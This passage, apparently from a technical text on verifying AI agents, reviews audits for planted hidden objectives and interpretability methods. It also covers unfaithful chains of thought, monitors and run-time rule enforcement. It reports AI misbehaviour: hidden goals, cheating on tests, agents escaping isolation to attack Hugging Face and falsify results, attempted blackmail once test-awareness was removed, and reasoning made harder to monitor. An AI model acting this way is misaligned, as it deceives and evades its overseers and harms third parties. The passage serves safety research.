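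The most promising reply for networks is that the theorem considers only behaviour, while researchers can also examine how a network reaches its decisions. The four explanations in the table describe different computations, and finding an internal estimate of the arrival time that affects the choice of route would support the first. Researchers would still have to assume that a structure with this role is a goal, but this assumption seems easier to defend than one about how rational the agent is.

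### Searching for planted objectives

To test whether investigators can discover a network's goal, researchers train a network to have a particular goal and don't tell the investigators what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

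One model and four teams are too few to establish a success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

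The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, and they ran 16 audits for every model and set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
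| Conversation, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus one of three tools in which a further model writes many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

Even with the best tool, 42% of audits failed. Success also varied widely between models. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. For this second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

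Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. If every attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 attempts would find the behaviour 99.9% of the time. With conversation alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts on one of the models with that behaviour.

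Access to activations helped less than the 2025 result might suggest. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training against confession. The human teams that succeeded in 2025 also had the training data, and their target had learned from documents, which Sheshadri and colleagues found makes models easier to audit. Sometimes the investigator failed to use the right clue from a tool. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool picked out activations related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

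#### Goals that are not there

An audit can also report a goal that a model does not have. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

AuditBench cannot measure how often this leads to a false verdict, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator knows there is one to find. An audit can also count as successful despite nine wrong guesses. In a real audit, the false alarm rate matters as much as the success rate. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 have a hidden goal, and that an audit detects 58% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. Only about six of its roughly 105 alarms would be correct. The 10% is invented, and a developer would need the real rate before acting on an alarm.

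The planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, because training on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces. Several are also habits rather than goals, such as one model's tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. An investigator who can find that habit may still be unable to tell whether an agent wants to get home or to reach the last stop.

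### Reading a network's internal representations

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations into a list of words the model is inclined to produce, either now or later (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). With it, they found traces of the objective planted in 2025.

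A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activations at layer ℓ when the model is at word t. The researchers calculated how a small change in these activations affects the final layer at the same word or a later one, t′, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying a set of activations by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for words, gives a reading of those activations. The averaging separates words that the model generally tends to produce from those that suit one particular text.

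The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words as the model from 2025 began to answer, even when the question was unrelated to the model's objective, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The lens showed neither word for a comparison model without the objective, and an older method of reading activations found neither word in the model with the objective. AuditBench came out before the lens, so its success rates for other tools do not apply to the lens.

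The result shows that traces of a planted objective can be visible on ordinary questions, but Gurnee and colleagues already knew which words to count. An investigator without that knowledge might overlook "reward" in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot". Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the representations that the lens can read, and a well-practised behaviour might not.

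Single words also don't show whether the model holds a belief or an intention, which is what a verifier most needs to know. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, and the lens showed "fake" as the model read them, which fits a belief about someone else's text. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and invented one, and the lens again showed "fake", which fits an intention of the model's own. AJPF's property language has separate operators for belief and intention, B and I, but the lens gave the same word for both, and the researchers had to infer the difference from the context.

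A study of a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks raises a similar doubt. On ordinary requests for code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which rarely appeared for a comparison model. But many of these words already appeared after training on documents about cheating, before any training on the tasks. They might reflect an intention to cheat, or only a subject that the documents had made prominent. Further training on the tasks strengthened the signal, which supports the idea that the model intended to cheat but does not rule out the other explanation.

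### Stated reasoning as evidence of reasons

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a chain of thought that anyone can read. Unlike a BDI agent's plan, which causes its actions, a chain of thought may accompany an agent's actions without causing them. To test this, researchers change something that may have caused a decision and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

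In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to test questions. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint was very probably the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows even more clearly that the reasons a model gives for a choice can differ from its cause. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Where the model had a clear preference, they started its answer with the option it did not prefer. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. Meanwhile, the lens showed the word "BUT" in capitals. The model's arguments cannot have caused the choice, because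 the researchers had already made it.

Written reasoning is more informative when a task is too difficult to do without it, because some of the work then has to appear in the text. It is also better evidence of a bad motive than of a good one. If an agent writes that it is going to cheat and then does, it has probably given a real reason, but an agent with a bad motive may also write nothing suspicious. Confessions still need checking, because some of those in AuditBench were false.

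#### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Developers use programs to check chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and these programs depend on how much the chains of thought reveal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quotes the model card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

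OpenAI notes that its findings about avoiding detection come largely from tests in which it told the model to do so, and that it found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. It takes this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But the decrease also appears in OpenAI's standard evaluations, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

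OpenAI also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. If the monitor relies partly on chains of thought, this could mean either that Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol or that it misbehaved just as often but revealed it half as often. Warnings based only on actions would distinguish between these explanations.

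Astra uses a looped design, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so allows more computation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra's own reasoning than by the prospect of other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

### Reconstructing motives after an incident

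In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a specified weakness in software. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts, including the chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned about the agents' reasons.

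Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. The investigators used AI programs to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The programs found that 97 agents showed interest in how the automatic scorer worked, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 in helping other agents. The programs classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier records for about 30.

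The categories overlap, and the agents had an average of 3.7 motives each, so it is hard to say which motive was decisive. METR adds that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The programs that classified the agents often made mistakes, and their classifications tended to reflect the agent's own point of view. Agents also falsified results in at least 96 transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments.

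Despite these weaknesses, the transcripts support some conclusions that a list of actions could not. The agents worked hard to make their solutions look legitimate because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI had not built any such check. Without the written reasoning, an observer might have taken this for an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff. The transcripts are also relevant to the distinction Fisher, Dennis and Webster draw between knowing and unknowing danger. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

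Claims about what the agents did not intend are weaker. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This conclusion comes from searching the text for such motives, and an agent can have a motive it never writes down.

The obvious way to identify the decisive motive is to repeat the situation with one thing changed. For example, investigators could tell new agents exactly how the scorer worked and see whether they still joined the attack. The investigators could not do this with the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their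 training data.

### When an agent believes that it is being tested

Tests assume that an agent will behave in use as it did in the test. A belief that the situation is a test can break this assumption, because it is one of the inputs to the decision. Suppose that an agent fails at a rate r₁ when it believes that someone is testing it and r₀ when it does not. If it holds this belief in a share a of tests and a share u of real situations, the two failure rates are

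in tests: a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀

in use: u × r₁ + (1 − u) × r₀

Suppose an agent never misbehaves when it believes it is in a test and misbehaves 7% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.35% of tests and 6.65% of real situations, a rate 19 times as high.

A verifier could check exhaustively whether a BDI agent acts differently when it is being tested. She would add a percept for "this is a test", and the model checker would try every situation with and without it. If no plan or rule mentions the percept, it cannot affect the agent's choices. A neural network has no list of percepts to search, and it can infer that it is being tested from details the tester never noticed.

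Language models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, which means that for a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real conversation, it gave the test the higher probability of being a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

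Recognising a test does harm only if it changes what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues examined this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office, where the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, first normally and then after removing concepts such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activations.

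| | Normal model | After removing the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote that the situation was a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| The model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

This experiment changes a suspected cause and observes the effect, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do. The model's written reasoning was partly accurate. It often wrote that it was in a test, and the representations behind that statement did influence its decision. In 93% of the altered runs, however, the model still did not attempt blackmail, usually on ethical grounds, so other factors also influenced it.

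The normal model did not resort to blackmail in any of 180 runs, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on its blackmail rate. The altered model's rate was more than four times that bound. The bound is therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave in a situation it believes is real.

The figures also suggest that the model can recognise a test without saying so. In about 52 of the normal runs (29%), it did not write that the situation was a test. If it had been unaware in those runs and had behaved like the altered model, it would have been expected to attempt blackmail about four times. The chance of seeing no attempts would be about 2% if the runs were independent. This is only a hint, because repeated runs of six scenarios are not fully independent and removing the concepts may have changed the model in other ways. But it gives developers a reason not to treat a fall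 in stated awareness as proof that their tests have become more convincing, since the model may only have stopped mentioning the test.

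## Checking decisions while the agent runs

An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass every test and fail in use. A run-time monitor is software that checks an agent's actions or assumptions during operation, so it avoids this problem. It needs no model of the agent's surroundings, because the real surroundings supply the events. It also follows only the run that actually happens, so the number of possible runs does not matter.

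A monitor's results cover only the run it checks. A year without an alarm does not show that the go-home agent is free of the fault at the bus stop, because the agent may never have missed a train that year. A monitor can detect a violation of a safety property because the violation happens at a definite moment. "The agent eventually gets home" is harder to monitor because the agent might always still arrive later, so the engineer has to add a deadline, such as midnight, before a monitor can detect a violation.

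Many monitors also act too late. One that raises an alarm after a bad action cannot prevent it. A monitor between the agent and its tools can block the action, but by then there may be no good action left. For example, the rover that turned back with 20% charge did not break the rule against running out of power until its last few metres, when every option was bad. To intervene in time, a monitor would have to predict how much charge the return journey needs, which again requires a model of the world.

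An agent's reasons are harder to monitor than its actions. A BDI agent stores its beliefs and intentions in its program, so a monitor can read them as they change. A monitor for a language-model agent usually has only the tool calls and the written reasoning, which may not include the agent's real reason for a decision.

### Detecting a broken assumption

A monitor can check whether the assumptions behind an earlier proof still hold. The shorter check of the cruise-control agent, for example, assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposed writing such assumptions once and generating from them both the environment that the model checker explores and a monitor, so that the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof used.

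*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that lets engineers write the assumptions in a small English-like language with three kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| When | When the car believes that the driver is accelerating, it believes that it is safe | The first belief can arise only while the second holds |
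| Before | The car believes that the driver is accelerating before it believes that it is at the speed limit | The first belief must arise earlier, but need not last |
| Cause | Action *a* causes the agent to believe *b* | The action always produces the belief |

A compiler turns these constraints into a description of every permitted sequence of events. An event occurs when the sensors add or remove a belief or the agent acts. The monitor moves to a new state after each permitted event and raises an alarm if an event is not allowed in its current state. In this study, the computation per event does not grow with the length of the run.

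For the assumption about the pedals, three states are enough: neither pedal, brake, and accelerator. Suppose that the driver brakes.

1. The sensors add the belief that the driver is braking, and the monitor moves from "neither pedal" to "brake".
2. With one foot still on the brake, the driver also presses the accelerator. The sensors add the belief that the driver is accelerating.
3. The "brake" state has no move for this event, so the monitor raises an alarm.

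The alarm shows that the car is in a situation the model checker never explored, not that the agent has made a mistake. The agent's printed plans let the car accelerate only if the driver is not braking, so this agent would probably keep braking. But Ferrando and colleagues consider a cruise-control system that crashes whenever both pedals are down. Such a system would still have passed the check, because the check never supplied both percepts together.

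The response to the alarm depends on the stage of development. During testing, the developers can drop the assumption and run the longer check, which is practical for an agent this small. After release, Ferrando and colleagues suggest involving a person or a failsafe system. Handing control to the driver seems unwise just after the driver has pressed both pedals, so a better failsafe might ignore the accelerator and slow down. Somebody also has to verify the failsafe, without relying on the assumption that just failed. The agent should resume only in a state that the original check covered, with no beliefs left over from the incident.

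The monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) reports which assumptions have failed, because a robot needs this information to recover by itself. Monitoring assumptions may also widen the range of conditions in which a robot is safe. In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016), a simulated service robot with such a monitor satisfied its safety property in more environments than its design assumptions covered.

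Monitoring can also reveal that an assumption was wrong from the start. The "before" constraint in the table requires the driver to accelerate before the car reaches the speed limit. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a car must accelerate to reach the limit, but a cruise-control agent can do this without the driver. A proof that used this constraint would not cover the agent's most ordinary task, and the monitor would raise an alarm on the first normal journey.

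Such a monitor still depends on the sensors. If the brake sensor is stuck at "not pressed", the driver can press both pedals without triggering an alarm. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) points out that standard monitors assume their information is complete, and extends the method to monitors that lack some of it. If a monitor cannot determine whether the brake is pressed, it should not report that there is no violation, so it will presumably have to leave more cases undecided.

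A related method deals with neural networks that interpret images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe, so it rules out no more than necessary. A monitor then checks the actual outputs against this assumption. Because the monitor cannot check whether the outputs are correct, it has to reject any sequence that could lead to danger, probably including some correct ones.

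### Enforcing a rule on a language-model agent

Monitors matter more for language-model agents, because nobody can prove much about their choices in advance. Suppose that a shop's customer-service agent must not open an order before it has authenticated the customer. If ◆ means "at some earlier time", the rule is

□(open_order ⇒ ◆authenticated)

A monitor for this formula only has to remember whether authentication has happened. That is too little, because a customer could authenticate as herself and then ask for somebody else's order. A better rule connects the two steps:

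□(open_order(o) ⇒ ◆(authenticated(u) ∧ u = owner(o)))

Whenever the agent opens an order o, it must already have authenticated the user u who owns it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. Developers write the rules in a special language with terms such as "before" and "after". Agent-C then handles each tool call as follows.

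1. It keeps a record of all earlier calls, with their inputs, their outputs and the relevant facts from the shop's database.
2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record provisionally and translates the record and the rules into one logical formula.
4. An automatic solver determines whether any continuation of the record could still satisfy the rules.
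5. If one could, the call goes ahead and Agent-C records the output. If not, the model has to generate a different call. After a set number of failures, the model receives an error message instead.

In one task from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a digital camera. If the agent tries to open her order at once, the record contains no authentication and no later call can fix this, so Agent-C rejects the call and steers the model towards looking her up by email. The lookup returns her user ID, which matches the owner of the order, and the agent is then allowed to open it. Kamath and colleagues also tried DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge whether the agent is following the policy. In that test, the agent opened the order immediately and disclosed its details.

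Rules about what an agent must do later are harder to enforce. If an agent must close every file it opens, it can always close them later, so the solver never rejects a call for breaking this rule. When the agent tries to finish with a file still open, Agent-C can only mark the session as ended in error. Its guarantee of full compliance therefore covers only sessions that end normally.

#### What 100% conformance means

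Kamath and colleagues report that agents using Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of tasks with every model tested. The table shows how often agents followed the rules without Agent-C, and how often they followed the rules *and* completed the task.

| Model and domain | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | Followed the rules and completed the task, without Agent-C | The same, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
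| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% conformance is not very surprising, because Agent-C lets through only calls that pass the check, and the researchers measured conformance against the same policies. They also report that Agent-C reduced harm to zero when customers had malicious aims. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful task in five of 17 retail cases (29%). But they counted a case as harmful only if the agent also broke the policy, so full conformance guarantees zero harm by this measure. The last two columns are better evidence for Agent-C, because its design doesn't ensure that agents will complete more tasks.

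The claim also depends on rules that people wrote by hand for two simulated domains, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An error in a rule does not lower the score. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The printed condition for gift cards only tests whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", so on its own it would allow a refund to a stranger's card.

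Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the database during a check. If two agents both confirm that an order hasn't been refunded and then both refund it, the shop pays twice even though each agent followed the rule. The rules cover only tool calls, so an agent could still falsely tell a customer that a refund is on its way.

### Simpler rules and earlier warnings

AgentSpec, an older system, uses rules that each consist of a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as blocking the action. According to Dantas and colleagues, it prevented over 90% of programming agents' unsafe executions and all hazardous actions by agents that control physical equipment, and it needs only milliseconds per rule.

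Kamath and colleagues obtained weaker results when they tested AgentSpec with Qwen3-32B. Agents followed the rules in 84.1% of retail tasks and 79.3% of airline tasks. They both followed the rules and completed the task in 37.4% of retail tasks, well below Agent-C, and 38.7% of airline tasks, slightly above it. The researchers say that AgentSpec cannot express conditions on the data that tools read and change, such as who owns an order. They also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and its developers might have written better ones. AgentSpec was faster than Agent-C. Ordinary tasks took an average of 409 seconds with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 333 without any safeguard.

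Both systems respond only when the agent proposes a forbidden action. ProbGuard instead estimates how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state later. It uses records of earlier runs to learn how often the agent moves from one state to another, and warns when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a household agent is in the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it turns the stove off with probability 0.4, leaves the room with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays. The chance that it eventually leaves with the stove on is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. When the doorbell rings, the probabilities change to 0.2 for turning off the stove and 0.6 for leaving, so the risk rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor issues a warning when the bell rings, while the agent is still in the kitchen.

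Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard warned of violations in autonomous driving up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, leaving about a third of it, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. ProbGuard's estimates depend on earlier runs in the same domain. If nobody rang the doorbell in those runs, the monitor has no basis for the 75%. An update to the agent could also make all of the monitor's probabilities wrong.

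### Safe steps and safe tasks

A high rate of safe actions can hide a much lower rate of safe tasks. If a task has n independent steps and each is safe with probability p, the whole task is safe with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps that are each 99% safe,

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so about 18% of tasks contain at least one unsafe step. To make 99% of the tasks safe, each step would have to be about 99.95% safe.

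Real steps are rarely independent. Dependence can lower the share of safe tasks only slightly, to 80% if no task contains more than one unsafe step, but can raise it to 99% if the unsafe steps all fall in the same tasks. The calculation also assumes a task is safe if all its steps are, which is not always true. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and send emails, but not to email the records to a stranger.

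An agent that does nothing takes no unsafe steps either, so a useful measure must also count whether the agent does its job. The safe success rate is

SSR = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

Tasks that the agent completes while breaking a rule count towards the unsafe success rate instead.

Suppose a monitor blocks 94% of the unsafe steps in the example above. The share of tasks with no unsafe step rises from 82% to about 99%. But if the agent gives up on every task in which the monitor intervenes and completes all the others, the safe success rate remains 82%, because the blocked tasks are left unfinished. The rate improves only if the agent finds a safe way to continue after a step is blocked.

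*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that agents seldom complete a task after a verifier intervenes. The study ran 2,970 τ-bench conversations with two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In some versions of the agent, a verifier examined each action beforehand, and in the strictest version it also had the shop's or airline's rules. Verifiers intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but agents still completed less than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. After an intervention, agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and sometimes almost none. The versions with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Many violations occurred because agents invented user IDs to get past authentication.

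This result comes from a single study, and the study's design may explain part of it. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, so it probably shared some of the agent's mistakes. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, so an intercepted action could still happen, though the researchers counted any resulting violation. It is also unclear what the 94% measures, because the abstract presents it as a share of actions and the introduction as a share of conversations.

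Dantas and colleagues call the result the most consequential single-study finding among the 38 studies they reviewed, but rate its certainty as "very low". This is their lowest grade, and it means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They give the same grade to seven of the field's nine main claims, including 100% conformance in closed domains and ProbGuard's warning times. They rate the other two "moderate" and none "high".

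Agent-C's results suggest that blocking need not reduce utility so much. Kamath and colleagues measured utility as a safe success rate on the same benchmark. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model than those in the other study, scored 11.3% on retail tasks without a safeguard and 42.1% with Agent-C. The two studies used different rules and different simulated customers, so their figures are not directly comparable. But Kamath and colleagues also tested DynaGuard on the same retail tasks, and it lowered the model's score to 7.2%. Both safeguards reject forbidden calls, but Agent-C checks calls with a solver instead of a second language model and makes the agent look for a permitted alternative immediately.

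## Judging whether the evidence is enough

When an agent is ready for release, its developers may have a proof about its decisions, test results for its sensors, simulations of its movements and a monitor to watch it in use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for deciding whether all this is enough. Fisher and colleagues define it as an organised argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use with respect to stated concerns, such as safety or security. When the concern is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

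To build an assurance case, engineers start from a claim, such as "this aircraft avoids collisions", and divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly. They also explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. They often draw the result as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation. Fisher and colleagues cite a survey of 82 works published between 1994 and 2016, which found that assurance cases were most common in transport, energy, medicine and the military.

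A careful author also lists what would defeat each claim. A new fact can contradict the claim, as when a sensor misses an aircraft. Evidence can also be correct but no longer relevant, as when a programmer changes the agent after it was model checked. A reviewer may not notice this problem because the proof still looks correct.

### A short case for an unmanned aircraft

Suppose that a company wants a small unmanned aircraft to inspect power lines over farmland, with no remote pilot. The regulator will accept at most one failure to avoid an oncoming aircraft per million flight hours. The company offers this case, in which all the numbers are invented:

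| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The aircraft meets another one head-on at most once per 1,000 flight hours | Traffic records for the area | A new airstrip opens nearby |
| 2. The sensors report the other aircraft in time | 5,000 test encounters without a miss | The test encounters differ from real ones |
| 3. An agent that believes another aircraft is approaching always chooses to turn right | Model checking of the agent's program with every combination of percepts | A later change to the program, or a fault in the model checker |
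| 4. The aircraft completes the turn in time | 50,000 simulated turns without a failure | The simulator leaves out strong gusts |
| 5. The aircraft flies only in daylight and good visibility | A run-time monitor that sends it home otherwise | Dirt on the monitor's camera |

By the first claim, a million flight hours bring at most 1,000 encounters, so the aircraft may fail in at most 0.1% of them. It can fail only if the sensors miss the other aircraft, the agent makes the wrong choice or the turn comes too late. The chance of failure is therefore no greater than the sum of these three chances, whether or not they are independent:

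P(failure) ≤ P(missed) + P(wrong choice) + P(late turn)

The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound from one set of tests. With two such bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 10%, so each now needs 97.5% confidence. Since ln 0.025 ≈ −3.7, the rule becomes 3.7/n:

3.7/5,000 + 0 + 3.7/50,000 ≈ 0.074% + 0.007% ≈ 0.081%

The zero comes from the proof and is valid only while the proof's assumptions hold. The total is below 0.1%, so the case succeeds in theory.

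Its weakest part is claim 2. Suppose that every test encounter involved an aircraft that broadcasts its position by radio. If one real encounter in 100 is with a glider that broadcasts nothing, and the sensors miss half of these gliders, the company's aircraft fails in 0.5% of encounters, five times the limit. Neither more tests of the same kind nor a stronger proof would reveal this, but ten test encounters with such gliders would have a 99.9% chance of doing so. The company could also narrow the claim by flying only where every aircraft must carry a transmitter.

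### What evidence each layer needs

Fisher and colleagues divide the evidence for a certificate by the layers of their design. The rules and principles layers sit above a reactions layer, which does the work of an autopilot.

| Layer | Available evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Simulation, physical tests, theorem proving about continuous motion | Model checking soon requires very coarse simplifications |
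| Rules | Model checking, theorem proving, automatic inspection of the code, monitors, tests | Regulators wrote the rules for people, who interpret them |
| Principles | Model checking of the agent's priorities, monitors that block unethical actions | Few methods exist, and the researchers knew of no proposal for testing this layer |

Some machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners, barely need the top layer because they can respond to almost any fault by switching themselves off. Unmanned aircraft cannot do this in flight, and Fisher and colleagues rate their potential harm as very high.

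They also want regulators to do more than list prohibitions. An automated air traffic controller could prevent conflicts by grounding every flight, so the regulator has to state how much traffic the system must handle. The regulator also has to state obvious requirements. A human controller doesn't need to be told not to direct two aircraft into each other, but a verifier can check only stated requirements.

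### Examining software as if it were a pilot

Fisher and colleagues suggest finding these unstated requirements by looking at how society licenses people for the same job. A pilot has to show skill at the controls, knowledge of the rules and an understanding of which rules matter most. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by entering a forbidden zone around empty land, the operator should inform air traffic control and enter the zone.

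Software has to be examined differently from people. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited, so they have to reason about the answers. Software could store every rule without being able to apply any of them. Fisher and colleagues therefore suggest testing it in scenarios where it has to apply the rules, or proving that it always follows them.

They would also examine abilities that no licence covers because everyone assumes pilots have them. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, notices an alarming vibration and does not want to die. A pilot would also notice a missing wing without a rule requiring the check. When an engine exploded on one flight and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, the pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Software would need an explicit way to reach the same conclusion. The cockpit is also designed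 around assumptions about its user, such as a minimum reaction time.

The comparison with licensing helps in choosing requirements for an agent, but not in deciding how much testing is enough. An examiner can learn a lot from a short driving test, because a person who handles ten junctions well will probably handle the eleventh. An agent may handle ten junctions perfectly and ignore the eleventh because two programmers spelled the name of an alert differently. Every copy of the agent will have the same fault, whereas pilots differ in their weaknesses. A pilot also keeps her licence as she gains experience, but a proof about one version of an agent's program does not cover the next, so each new version has to be verified again.

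A model checker can search through every decision a small BDI agent might make, which nobody can do for a pilot. A language-model agent can't be searched this way, yet it has all the drawbacks of software. Luckcuck thinks developers should choose an AI technique much as they would choose a person for the job, by asking how anyone could check its decisions and how much confidence those checks deserve.

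### What current standards accept

Aviation regulators already have a process for accepting evidence from formal methods. DO-178C is the main standard for approving software in civil aircraft, and its supplement DO-333, published in 2011, adapts the requirements for developers who use formal methods. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, recommends formal methods for all but the lowest level of safety requirements. EN 50128, the standard for railway software, highly recommends automatic inspection of the code.

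A developer could submit a proof that an agent's program has a certain property, but it would be harder to show that this property covers what the regulator expects of a pilot. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most standards contained little or nothing about autonomy, and that aviation standards had relatively little on even partly autonomous operation. They considered the proofs about the Rules of the Air necessary for certification but not sufficient.

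Driverless trains are harder to approve when they make their own decisions about where it is safe to go. Driverless underground trains in Nuremberg had by then run for over a decade without an accident, but a control centre or trackside equipment still gave trains permission to enter each section of track. Researchers were investigating trains that would decide this for themselves, and it was unclear how such a system could be approved.

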